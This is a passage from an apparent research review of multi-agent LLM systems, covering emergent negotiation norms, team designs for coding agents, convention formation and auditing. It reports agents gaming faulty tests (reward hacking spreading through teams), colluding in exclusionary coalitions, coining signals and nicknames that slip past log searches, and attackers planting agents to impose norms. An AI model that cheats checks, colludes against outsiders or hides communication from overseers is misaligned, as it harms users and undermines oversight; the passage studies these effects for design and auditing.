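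### Promises among coding agents

In *SCARCE*, the auction for computing time, Kumar and colleagues had each of five agents negotiate while also rebuilding a compiled program without its source code. An agent could not run the program, compile code or test anything until it won time on the one machine they shared. Each agent had 25 minutes and 1,000 credits per task, and no turn could last longer than five minutes.

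Before each turn, the agents stated what position they wanted, for how long and at what price. They could then argue their case, send private messages and vote on the order. Their instructions made price the main consideration, but didn't specify how to break ties or whether to return favours.

Some agents filled these gaps with lasting rules. One agent proposed settling ties by task number, and another later cited this as the established rule. In another case, Kimi K3 agents disputed whether a precedent applied. In round 19, one agent had given up first place because the group's convention favoured the shorter job. In round 31, the convention favoured that agent, and it reminded its rival of the precedent. The rival argued that this case was different because, for the first time, the shorter job and the tighter deadline belonged to different agents.

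Agents also honoured private deals when they would have gained by breaking them. One reasoned that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment".

Kumar and colleagues analysed more than 1,500 trajectories, or records of agents' activity, from eight models. The table gives the percentage of negotiating rounds in the first task that contained each behaviour. A round could contain several, and a dash means that the researchers reported none:

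| Model | Reciprocity | Forming coalitions | Protecting a reputation | Making rules | Shortest job first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 19 | 14 | 30 | 19 | 44 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | 18 | 27 | 6 | 5 | 26 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21 | 16 | 1 | 5 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.6 | – | – | – | – | 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | – | – | – | 14 |
| Haiku 4.5 | – | – | – | 2 | 29 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 | – | – | – | 15 |

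All the models at least sometimes ran short jobs first, a standard scheduling method. Promises, coalitions and concern for reputation appeared almost entirely in the recent frontier models. Giving GPT-5.6 Luna more time to reason made its strategies more varied but produced none of these behaviors.

Memory was also necessary, at least for GLM-5.3, the only model tested for this. When its agents could remember only the current round, reciprocity, coalitions and concern for reputation all fell to zero. But the prompt told agents with no history to reason from the current round alone, so that instruction may have contributed to the result.

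The designers also made it much easier for promises and rules to last. They had a language model condense old negotiations and told it to preserve conditional promises almost word for word, along with any agreed method of breaking ties. That instruction can't explain the content of the rules, though, or why other models with the same prompts made hardly any promises.

The order in *SCARCE* therefore goes beyond what the designers wrote into the auction. A drive to finish the task doesn't by itself explain it, because all the agents had that goal and only some built institutions. Those agents differed from the rest in the model they ran on. The experiment can't show whether they kept promises because they valued future dealings or because their training text described people who do. Either way, a designer has to account for agents that sometimes give up an immediate advantage to keep their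 word.

As bids rose over a run, promises and coalitions often gave way to bidding wars. The designers may have encouraged this too, because a report after each task urged agents to abandon any strategy that hadn't led to a finished program, and no agent finished one in the first task.

Kumar and colleagues also describe an incident at OpenAI in which nobody had planned for the agents to negotiate. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation used a shared store of software packages as a message board. They invented signals such as HOLD and VETO to manage shared files, and pressed one another to keep earlier commitments. Because no designer had supplied the channel or the signals, the models' training is a likely source of both.

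Some of the institutions in *SCARCE* harmed outsiders. In an exclusionary coalition, an agent gave a turn to its partner although other agents had similar needs. This happened in 6% of rounds with GLM-5.2, 3% with Kimi K3 and 2% with Opus 5. Agreeing to take turns at winning also resembles bid rotation, which cartels use. If only the most advanced agents can join such coalitions, people who use cheaper agents may get less computing time without knowing why.

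### Controls that would separate the sources

Most of these studies lack at least one comparison that could rule out another explanation for the order:

| Possible source | Control | Result that would point to this source |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the environment | Replace the agents with programs that choose at random or follow a fixed script | The same order appears |
| Drift when agents rewrite strategies | Remove agents at random instead of by score | The same trend appears |
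| Training | Use different models, and versions of one model before and after further training | The order changes with the model |
| Recall of a familiar story | Change the names, and the payoffs so that the familiar answer is wrong | The agents still give the familiar answer |
| A drive or goal | Change only the drive | The order changes with the drive |

Every group of Claude agents in a pilot by Downes and colleagues finished with exactly 30 units in the shared stock. The first control showed that this was not evidence of coordination, because scripted agents that took enough from the stock also finished with 30. The refilling rule led to that total.

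A researcher could also let subordinates leave in *Artificial Leviathan*. If agents then stayed under one ruler, their choices would be sustaining the arrangement. Anagnou and Salge recommend a similar intervention for norms in general, removing the agents' means of rewarding or punishing one another. If a pattern persists after that, it may never have depended on social pressure among those agents.

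Recall is harder to rule out, because changing the names may not be enough. Anagnou and Salge discuss a simulation of the El Farol Bar problem, a well-known puzzle in which people want to visit a bar only if it isn't too crowded. Shortening the name to "Bar" didn't change how the agents behaved, but they could still have recognised the puzzle from its structure. On the shared server, a better test would make the textbook answer wrong, for example by having a long job lose all its data unless it started immediately. Agents that still ran the short jobs first would probably be repeating a rule they had learned.

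To test a drive, designers need to separate a real consequence from a description of one. Downes and colleagues suggest showing agents the same falling reserve but not removing them when it runs out. On the server, two groups could see the same backlog report, but only one would actually lose computing time when a job was overdue. If both groups formed the same queue, the real loss would not explain it.

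## Do fixed roles or self-organisation get more work done?

Recent experiments have compared agents with assigned roles to agents that divide the work themselves. The results seem to conflict, partly because researchers use "self-organisation" to describe very different designs.

### Four ways to divide a task

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, ran more than 25,000 tasks with groups of 4 to 256 LLM agents. The tasks were invented business problems, such as planning a company's move to a stricter security system. The main comparison was between four protocols, which differ in what an agent knows when it starts work:

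| Protocol | What an agent knows | Quality, 8 agents | Quality, 16 agents | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | The role that a lead agent gave it | 0.640 | 0.767 | 0.774 |
| Sequential | The finished work of every agent before it | 0.724 | 0.875 | 0.829 |
| Broadcast | The roles that all the agents intend to take | 0.510 | Not tested | 0.580 |
| Shared | The roles that agents took in earlier tasks | 0.503 | Not tested | 0.589 |

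Under the Sequential protocol, the agents act in a fixed order, but each chooses its own role and may sit the task out. Under Shared, the most autonomous protocol, they all choose at once, so two agents may both decide to write the tests because neither can see the other's choice. Under Sequential, the later agent would find the tests already written and do something else.

Among the groups of eight, Sequential scored 44% higher than Shared. Shared's 0.503 isn't comparable with Sequential's 0.875, because the groups of eight ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller model than the Claude Sonnet 4.6 used for the groups of 16, and had a different mix of tasks.

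Freedom to choose roles may not be the main reason Sequential beat Coordinator. Sequential's agents also saw one another's finished work, while Coordinator's agents worked in parallel. Testing a fixed order with assigned roles would have separated these two effects. In another test with eight agents, Claude scored 0.594 when agents chose their roles and 0.574 when the roles were fixed. That 0.020 gain is much smaller than Sequential's lead of 0.108 over Coordinator, although the two tests differed in other ways.

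The result was reversed for GLM-5, a weaker model, which scored 0.519 with free roles and 0.574 with fixed ones. Dochkina concludes that self-organisation helps only models above some level of ability, and suggests that weaker ones are worse at judging their own competence. Claude agents sat out 8.6% of the time and GLM-5 agents 0.8%, which doesn't fit Dochkina's claim that weaker models sit out too often. GLM-5 still scored higher under Sequential (0.800) than under Coordinator (0.713). It may have needed help choosing a role but benefited from seeing finished work.

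The resilience scores rank Sequential and Coordinator well above the other two, but Dochkina gives no formula for them. In a separate test with 32 agents, quality recovered within one round after some agents were removed or a quarter were switched to a different model. That test used other ways of coordinating, so it doesn't explain the differences between these four.

A language model assigned all the quality scores. It rated each answer from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness, and Dochkina divided the total by 16. A score of 0.875 is 14 points, and 0.767 is about 12.3. Dochkina acknowledges that such judges may favour long answers and has not yet compared the scores with human ratings. Sequential is also slow. If each step takes a minute, 16 agents need 16 minutes, while a coordinator and its parallel workers need about two.

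### Cursor's designs

Software is a stricter test, because code either works or doesn't. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, tried several ways of getting many agents to build a web browser.

Cursor started with equal agents that used a shared file to claim work and see what the others were doing. An agent had to lock the file before changing it. Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and 20 agents slowed to the throughput of one to three. Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected a change only if the file had changed in the meantime. This reduced the waiting but not the confusion. The agents also kept to small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the difficult parts.

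Next, Cursor separated the roles. A planner wrote the plan, an executor led the work, workers carried out tasks and a judge decided whether to run another round. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round took as long as its slowest worker. The agents also couldn't revise the plan until the next round, so some kept going in an unhelpful direction.

To make the system more flexible, Cursor gave the planning to the executor and later removed the judge. The executor now had to plan, research, assign tasks, review code, merge changes and decide when the project was finished. It paused at random, did the workers' tasks itself and declared the project finished too early. Lin thinks this happened because it had too many duties.

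In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It can hand part of the goal to a subplanner, which can divide that part further. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code without contacting other workers, and sends a report to the planner that requested the task. The system ran for a week and peaked at about 1,000 commits, or saved sets of changes, per hour.

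Cursor got this speed partly by checking less. It removed an agent that had inspected and merged everyone's work, because hundreds of workers were waiting for it. When Cursor required every commit to be free of errors, one typo could stop the whole system because many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. Lin accepted a small, steady rate of errors and suggests cleaning up before release.

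This is Cursor's account of its own engineering, and it doesn't include a controlled comparison. Cursor kept adjusting the prompts as it changed the design, and Lin wrote in an earlier post, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, that the prompts mattered more than the models or the surrounding software. Cursor also has a commercial interest in the result, because fleets of agents have become one of its core products, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*.

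### Why planners and workers weren't enough

Cursor later made a closer comparison, which Lin describes in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. It had an old and a new version of the system rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, using the same models and the same amount of time. After four hours, the new version passed between 73% and 85% of a hidden test suite, depending on the models, and the old version passed between 11% and 77%. Every run of the new version eventually passed all the tests.

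Both versions had planners and workers, so the experiment doesn't compare fixed roles with self-organisation, but it does show that those roles can be far from enough. With Grok 4.5, the old version produced more than 70,000 conflicting edits in under two hours, and Cursor stopped it. Planners that didn't know about each other had designed the same component in different ways, and the project ended up with three separate SQL packages.

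In the new version, Cursor told planners to make sure no two of them were deciding the same question. Agents recorded design decisions in shared documents, and a neutral agent resolved conflicting edits. Agents also maintained a short guide for later agents. With the same model, the new version had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. Cursor made all these changes together, so the result doesn't show how much each one helped.

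Separate roles let Cursor use cheaper models for most of the work. The project cost $1,339 with Opus 4.8 as planner and the cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker, compared with $10,565 with GPT-5.5 in both roles.

### A team without a planner

Agents can sometimes share a large project without a leader. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents of equal rank write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. An agent claimed a task by creating a small file named after it. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made one of them choose another. In two weeks, the agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux operating system, at a cost of just under $20,000.

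Cursor's agents had competed for one lock on the whole list of work, while each of Carlini's locks covered a single task, so an agent that found a task taken could immediately start another. Carlini also gave some agents special duties, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation, so the team had some roles.

The arrangement worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests. But building the core of Linux was one large task, and the agents all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini changed the test so that an existing compiler handled most of the files and the new compiler handled a random selection. This divided the work among the agents, who then found different bugs in different files, though Carlini still didn't tell them which bugs to fix.

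### Assigning tasks and discovering them

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues made a more controlled comparison in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026). They gave 20 programming subtasks to each team of up to five agents. Some teams received fixed assignments, while others chose tasks as they went along.

| Median result | Assigned tasks | Self-chosen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Speed relative to one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
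| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Extra wait for the slowest agent | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

The self-organising teams were typically slower than one agent working alone. Their agents edited the same files at the same time and started tasks before the work those tasks depended on was ready. Their one advantage was that a fast agent could take over work from a slow one.

Even a perfect assignment can speed up only work that agents can do at the same time. If *p* is the share of such work, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up from *s* agents to 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). Five agents can work at most 3.6 times as fast as one when *p* is 90%, and 1.2 times as fast when it is 20%.

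The researchers had already divided the work and knew which subtasks depended on which. On many projects, agents discover this only after they start. Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs*, designed a system called LATTE for such cases. A lead agent drafts a chart of tasks and their dependencies, assigns work and can reassign a task that has stalled. Workers can claim any task that is ready and propose new ones. Teams of five agents analysed data, fixed bugs and extended a software library:

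| Design | Accuracy | Tokens used | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATTE | 80% | 148,000 | 3.5 minutes |
| Equal agents | 74% | 419,000 | 3.7 minutes |
| Leader assigns every task | 70% | 379,000 | 5.9 minutes |
| Plan fixed at the start | 58% | 297,000 | 6.0 minutes |
| MetaGPT's fixed roles | 34% | 397,000 | 11.5 minutes |

LATTE's lead in accuracy over equal agents was small enough to be due to chance. The difference in waste was much clearer. Equal agents overwrote each other's work 35 times per trial, compared with four under LATTE.

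The fixed plan did badly mainly when the agents had to discover what needed doing. It scored 44% on fixing bugs, while LATTE scored 100%. When extending the library, the agents knew every required function in advance, and both designs scored 40%. A designer who can list the work beforehand may lose little accuracy by fixing the plan, though LATTE was still faster. The comparison may be biased towards LATTE, because its developers also designed the tasks.

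### Which tasks benefit from a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams with single agents on six kinds of task, keeping the tools, prompts and total computing budget the same. In the table, central coordination means one agent assigned work and combined the results. Agents working separately couldn't communicate, and the system joined their answers. The last two columns give the change relative to a single agent, so +80.8% means success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

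| Task | Single agent's success | Central coordination | Working separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information online | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, because one can read the news while another reads company filings. In Minecraft, however, each step depends on the last. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the item in three steps. A team gave the recipe and the inventory to separate agents, then used much of its budget exchanging messages about them. Extra computing might reduce the loss, but a company would still be paying for unnecessary work.

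A central coordinator wasn't always the best choice, even where teams helped. Agents that debated as equals gained 9.2% when finding information online and 5.6% on office tasks. In financial analysis they gained 74.5%, slightly less than teams with a coordinator.

Teams generally stopped helping once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks. If this threshold holds for newer models, which can do more alone, fewer tasks will benefit from a team. A team may not help even when a single agent scores low, as happened on the command-line tasks.

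Kim and colleagues also used the extra work in the agents' records to estimate how errors spread. With a single agent set at 1, the estimate was 4.4 under central coordination, 7.8 among equals and 17.2 for agents working separately. A coordinator can catch mistakes before combining the results, but nobody checks the work of separate agents. Separate agents failed 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53% that single agents failed, so the 17.2 doesn't mean 17 times as many wrong answers. The estimate also didn't significantly predict success once the researchers had accounted for other factors.

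Checking is only useful if a team acts on what its best-informed member knows. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had four models without assigned roles discuss exam questions and then vote. Depending on the exam, the teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% below their best member. Telling the teams which member was the expert didn't solve the problem, because they tended to compromise instead of deferring to the expert.

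### What each designer fixed

Lin concluded from Cursor's experience that the right amount of structure is somewhere in the middle. That is too vague to guide a design. Kim and colleagues tested a mixture in which agents had a coordinator and could also talk directly, and coordination failures rose to 12.4%, compared with 1.8% under the coordinator alone. It is more useful to ask which parts of the work a designer fixed:

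| Design | Order | Information | Ownership of tasks | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dochkina's Sequential | Fixed | All finished work | Open | Open |
| Dochkina's Shared | Open | Roles in earlier tasks | Open | Open |
| Cursor's equal agents | Open | One shared file | Claimed, with unreliable locks | Open |
| Cursor's final browser design | Set by planners | Own task for workers, reports for planners | One planner per part, one worker per task | Planner or worker |
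| Carlini's team | Open | Shared code and tests | One lock per task | Mostly open |
| LATTE | Set by dependencies | Own task and those it builds on | One agent per task | Lead or worker |

The successful designs all had some way to keep agents from unknowingly doing the same work. Sequential showed each agent what the others had finished, and Carlini used locks. Cursor's final design used planners, though they sometimes failed, as the old version's three SQL packages show. Dochkina's Shared protocol and Cursor's equal agents had no reliable way to prevent duplicate work.

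Specialist roles such as architect or tester seem to matter less than roles that set who divides the work and who does it. The roles that helped in Cursor's system and LATTE were mainly of this second kind. This fits the results, but the experiments differed in so many other ways that it remains a hypothesis.

On the shared server, the compiling, downloading and training jobs are largely separate, so one lock per job might be enough. If the tests need the compiled program, the designer could also make them wait until compiling finishes. But if all four agents had to repair the same broken program, one of them should probably be responsible for the repair, unless the designer could split it up as Carlini did.

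The agents in these experiments shared a goal, so one of Carlini's agents lost nothing when it found a task locked, and an agent in Dochkina's fixed order had no reason to want an earlier place. If the agents on the server work for different people, one might lock the graphics card before needing it or exaggerate the urgency of its job. The agents in SCARCE competed for computing time and bargained over their order, whereas Dochkina could simply impose an order. A design that prevents accidental duplication therefore may not work when an agent can gain by obstructing another.

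## Can designers predict and correct what the agents will do?

When agents can gain by obstructing one another, a team needs to know how much control it has over them. Designers may be able to predict an outcome before the agents run, inspect it while it forms, or change it afterwards, and a design can allow one of these without the others. Suppose the agents on the shared server develop a custom of always letting the compiling agent go first. The team might not have predicted this but could still notice it in the log and end it with a new rule. Or the team might have predicted the custom but be unable to end it because the agents belong to other people.

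### How the four approaches compare

| Approach | Predict | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed roles and rules | Reliable for what agents can't do, poor for how well they do their duties | Compare each action with the agent's permissions | Edit the rule or the prompt |
| Built-in motives | Calculate the result in a simple game; otherwise, train the agents and see | Read the reward formula, which doesn't reveal what the agents learned from it | Retrain the agents, if the designer owns them |
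| Primitive drives | Run the society many times and count the outcomes | Look for patterns that nobody has named in advance | Change a drive and start again, or intervene in the running society |
| Designed institutions | Work out the penalties, but not how agents will react to them | Read the institution's own log | Amend the rules while the agents run |

A proof that a social law works gives the firmest prediction in the table, but only about what the law covers. Institutions are easier to amend than motives because changing them doesn't require retraining the agents, but their results are harder to predict. For example, fines and warnings reduced collusion between firms without ending it.

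The same institution can also produce very different societies. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes Emergence World, a simulated town whose agents can vote and make laws, but also steal and set fire to buildings. The town that ran on Grok lost all ten agents within four days. The Gemini town kept all ten, with conflict and property destruction towards the end. The GPT-5-mini town lost all ten with little violence, and a town with a mixture of models kept three. Someone who knew only the town's rules could not have predicted these results.

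### Predicting a convention

Testing each agent alone may not help either. Darius and colleagues warn that a system can behave badly even when every component behaves well. Anthropic expects that harmless quirks in individual agents might compound into unwanted results.

In the naming game, paired agents try to choose the same name. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, found that groups of agents settled on a shared name within 15 rounds with three of the four models tested, where a round is one interaction per member of the group. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups whose names could be any of the 26 letters of the alphabet.

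To find out why groups favoured certain names, the researchers reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M. Agents with no memory chose each about half the time, but the groups didn't:

| Model | Agents' first choice of M | Groups that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 70B | About 50% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

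The Claude result is close enough to an even split that chance could explain it. The Llama results are not.

The bias appeared only after agents had some history. In their second interaction, Llama 3.1 agents treated Q and M alike, nearly always keeping a letter that had matched and dropping one that hadn't. The difference came in the third interaction, among agents that had failed twice. Those that had tried M and then Q went back to M 84.8% of the time, while those that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. Across the likely histories, this raised the chance of choosing M to 56.3%. Agents then met M more often, which made M more likely to succeed, until everyone used it.

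A designer who tested single agents would therefore have found no bias, but could have found it by testing how agents respond to each possible history. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* reports such a test. The agent and its partner each choose one of two words, so each interaction has four possible results, and an agent that remembers up to five interactions can have 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 memories. Flint and colleagues measured how likely a model was to choose each word with each memory, then calculated what a whole population would do.

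Their calculations matched the simulations of large groups, where chance matters less. For one pair of words, the share of GPT-4o groups that settled on the favoured word rose from 62.6% to 72.0%, 98.1% and 100% as the groups grew. The calculations also explained why, for two pairs of words, large groups of Llama agents failed to agree on either word. Emergent conventions can therefore sometimes be predicted, even when they can't be predicted from the individuals' first choices.

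This kind of prediction is limited to simple cases. The agents were identical, chose between two words and remembered five interactions. A coding agent that has read a day's worth of files and messages could have any of far more histories than anyone could test. Results also don't carry over between models, so a team would have to repeat its measurements whenever it changed models. For the words "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his", although the individual agents had nearly identical preferences.

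The team on the server could instead run its agents together many times before deploying them. It should use the group size it plans to deploy, because a bias may appear only above a certain size. When Llama agents chose between "straight" and "gay", individual agents preferred "straight", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how strongly agents followed the majority in groups of 20 to 500, using three newer models. This tendency stayed about the same or grew slightly with group size, while the models' own preferences weakened. Larger groups are therefore probably at least as likely as small ones to settle on something their designers don't want.

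### Overturning a convention

Changing a convention can be easier than predicting it. Flint Ashery and colleagues started with groups that had long agreed on one letter, so that every agent remembered only successes with it. They then replaced some agents with committed ones that always used the other letter, and looked for the smallest number that could convert the rest:

| Model | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
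|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10 of 24 | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

The share of committed agents needed to make a group abandon its convention ranged from 2% to 67%, compared with about 25% in a similar experiment with people. Llama 3.1 groups that had agreed on Q abandoned it without any committed agents.

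The team on the server could use this method to move its agents from queue.txt to jobs.txt, by adding agents that list their jobs only in jobs.txt. The number needed would depend on the model and on whether the model was already more likely to choose one of the names. Putting the new file name in every agent's prompt would be simpler, but that isn't possible when the agents belong to different owners. Anyone else who can add an agent or take one over could also use the method. Flint Ashery and colleagues warn that attackers could use it to impose their own norms.

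### Spreading cooperation

Getting a group to cooperate in a social dilemma is harder than changing a convention. *You Only Align Once* tested whether a few trained agents could persuade others to cooperate in the Red-Black Game, a Prisoner's Dilemma between two teams of five.

Each team chooses Black to cooperate or Red to defect. Both gain 3 points if both choose Black, and both lose 3 if both choose Red. If only one chooses Red, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. The game has ten rounds, and the payoffs are multiplied by 3 in round five, by 5 in round eight and by 10 in round ten, so the temptation to defect grows. Before each round, the members of a team take turns recommending a choice and arguing for it, then vote.

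The researchers had a larger model, Kimi K2, play 10,000 games and explain its choices. They kept examples in which it cooperated and gave reasons based on the good of both teams, whatever the opponent had done, and discarded any that argued for retaliation. They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, on these examples. Teams of five untrained Qwen agents cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. Replacing one agent with a trained one raised this to 62.2%, and teams of five trained agents cooperated in 95.6%.

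Ordinary extra training doesn't explain the effect. Teams with one agent trained on general reasoning problems cooperated in 41% of rounds, and teams made up entirely of them in only 31%. Training wasn't always necessary. When prompted to promote cooperation, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, had more influence than the trained agent.

The improvement varied with the story used to present the game. In a smaller set of runs, one trained agent raised cooperation from 38% to 80% when the story was about teams requesting graphics processors, but only from 32% to 36% when it was about a trade war.

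The researchers attribute the influence to argument. When they allowed trained agents only to state their votes, cooperation fell sharply:

| Trained agents out of five | Could argue | Could only state a vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 2 | 82% | 44% |
| 3 | 89% | 50% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |

But the last two rows suggest that silencing the trained agents also changed their own votes, so the fall in cooperation isn't purely a measure of how well they had persuaded the others. The three trained agents are a majority, so if they had always voted Black, the team would have cooperated every time.

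Some of the effect lasted after the trained agents left. In teams that had reached full cooperation with three trained agents, cooperation fell to 82.5% when untrained agents replaced them. The remaining agents may have accepted the norm, or cooperation may have lasted only because they could still see the result of the previous round.

An agent's influence also depends on how many others hear its arguments. In the Red-Black Game, every teammate hears every argument. The researchers also put trained agents into a version of Sugarscape in which agents trade sugar and spice in pairs. When 20% of the agents were trained altruists, 9.7% of late encounters between two untrained agents ended in a trade, compared with 17.9% when there were no altruists and 55.3% when half the agents were altruists. On the server, one well-behaved agent would be able to reach the whole group through a message board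 that all agents read, but many more well-behaved agents would be needed if messages were private.

The method can also spread defection. Cooperation fell from 62% to 13% when an agent trained to argue for defection was placed among untrained Llama 3.1 8B agents.

### Spreading cheating

Bad conduct can spread without anyone training an agent to promote it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. Vaid told the agents not to write code around particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using GPT-5.6 Luna.

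When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any of their teammates' work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepted code if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 single agents who read this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who were in a team with an empty record and did not read it.

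Teammates' submissions then appeared in a shared record, labeled accepted or rejected. 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Seeing the cheat showed agents a method that worked, and the "accepted" label made it look permitted.

Taking back the permission only partly solved the problem. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated too.

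Warnings were more effective, provided they came early. When a record contained one unlabeled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That fell to 12 of 80 after an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in a team chat warning, and to 2 of 80 after two warnings. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. The warning's location also mattered. In one experiment, a note that an honest agent left in the record above its own code made almost no difference.

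Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and the system did not accept or reject any work. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After three more rounds, 30% of agents were cheating in networks where the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% in networks where they posted warnings.

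The habit could also persist on new problems. In a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Restarting agents may therefore be an easy way to interrupt a bad norm, although the agents also lose any useful context they had.

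Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times. But Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments the first cheat was planted.

In the Red-Black Game and these experiments, teammates influenced agents in opposite directions. Agents look to their teammates to learn what works and what the group accepts, so a designer can steer many agents by influencing a few. A faulty test can have the same effect by accident. In Vaid's teams, agents followed a bad example whether or not the cheater promoted it. When the cheater recommended its approach in the chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, and when it said nothing, 54 did.

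### Instructions that don't settle conduct

Vaid's agents had a lawful objective and a clear rule, but most broke the rule when placed among the wrong peers. Assigning agents a harmful role does not control their behavior any more reliably. In the Sugarscape test, two populations of 100 agents received the same prompt telling them to exploit others. Untrained agents completed 21.6% of their trades, while agents previously trained on the Red-Black Game completed 91.5%. The training had largely overridden the assigned role.

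The auction in SCARCE shows that agents can depart from a designer's plan without breaking a rule. Kumar and colleagues gave the agents a lawful goal and made price the main consideration, but one agent gave up first place to a lower bidder, citing a principle about deadlines that it had "consistently honored". An agent's owner might reasonably object that nobody had authorised it to give away an advantage it had offered to pay for.

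Agents also changed how hard they competed. In the first task, GLM-5.3 agents with little time left bid 101 credits on average, and those with plenty of time bid 46. By the third task this had reversed, with agents short of time bidding 70 and the others 225. The researchers think that agents near their deadlines had learned to recognise when they couldn't finish, and yielded to the others. That may have been good for the group, but an owner would want to know that the agent had given up. In the fourth task the two groups bid almost the same, so the reversal wasn't a reliable guide to what agents would do next.

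### Inspecting norms as they form

Kumar and colleagues recommend auditing such arrangements continually. For their own audit, they had a language model read the agents' negotiations alongside research in economics and game theory and suggest categories of behaviour. It suggested more than 30, which they cut by hand to 21. Three language models then labelled each round. Using language models makes a large audit practical, but a norm that resembles nothing in the economics literature might not get a category.

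An auditor also needs to see private messages, since a log of only public bids would omit many of the promises behind those bids. Models that formed more alliances and traded more favours generally sent more private messages. GLM-5.3 sent over seven times as many as Kimi K2.6, which formed no coalitions.

The auditor should be separate from the agents it judges. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) simulates institutions such as a treasury or a parliament, with agents playing each one under assigned objectives, powers and limits. A different language model reads the transcript in fixed-length segments and scores integrity failures against a written rubric.

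Agents may also invent terms that outsiders don't understand. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, reports that agents in one simulated world nicknamed independent reviewers "cold hands". A search of the log for "reviewer" would miss this nickname. Elsewhere, agents said "the ledger remembers" to warn that an agent's record could be held against it. Baronchelli also cites the July 2026 incident at OpenAI as a case of agents forming their own conventions.

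The vocabulary that agents share may be small enough for designers to follow. In *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies*, Baronchelli and colleagues (2026) tracked names in more than 2.5 million messages from simulated towns, grid worlds and a public social network. Agents coined many names, but few became shared. After agents in one town tried to write outside their simulation, a burst of new names followed. A sudden increase in new terms might therefore be a useful alarm, although one town is weak evidence.

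With open models, designers can also examine the agents' internal activity. Vaid trained a detector on the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B to recognise when the model had been told that cheating was allowed. On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant explicit permission, agents that saw a cheat labelled as accepted scored 0.49, and agents that saw the same cheat without the label scored 0.35. The margins of error overlapped, so the method can't yet reliably distinguish the two cases.

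### Are emergent norms uncontrollable?

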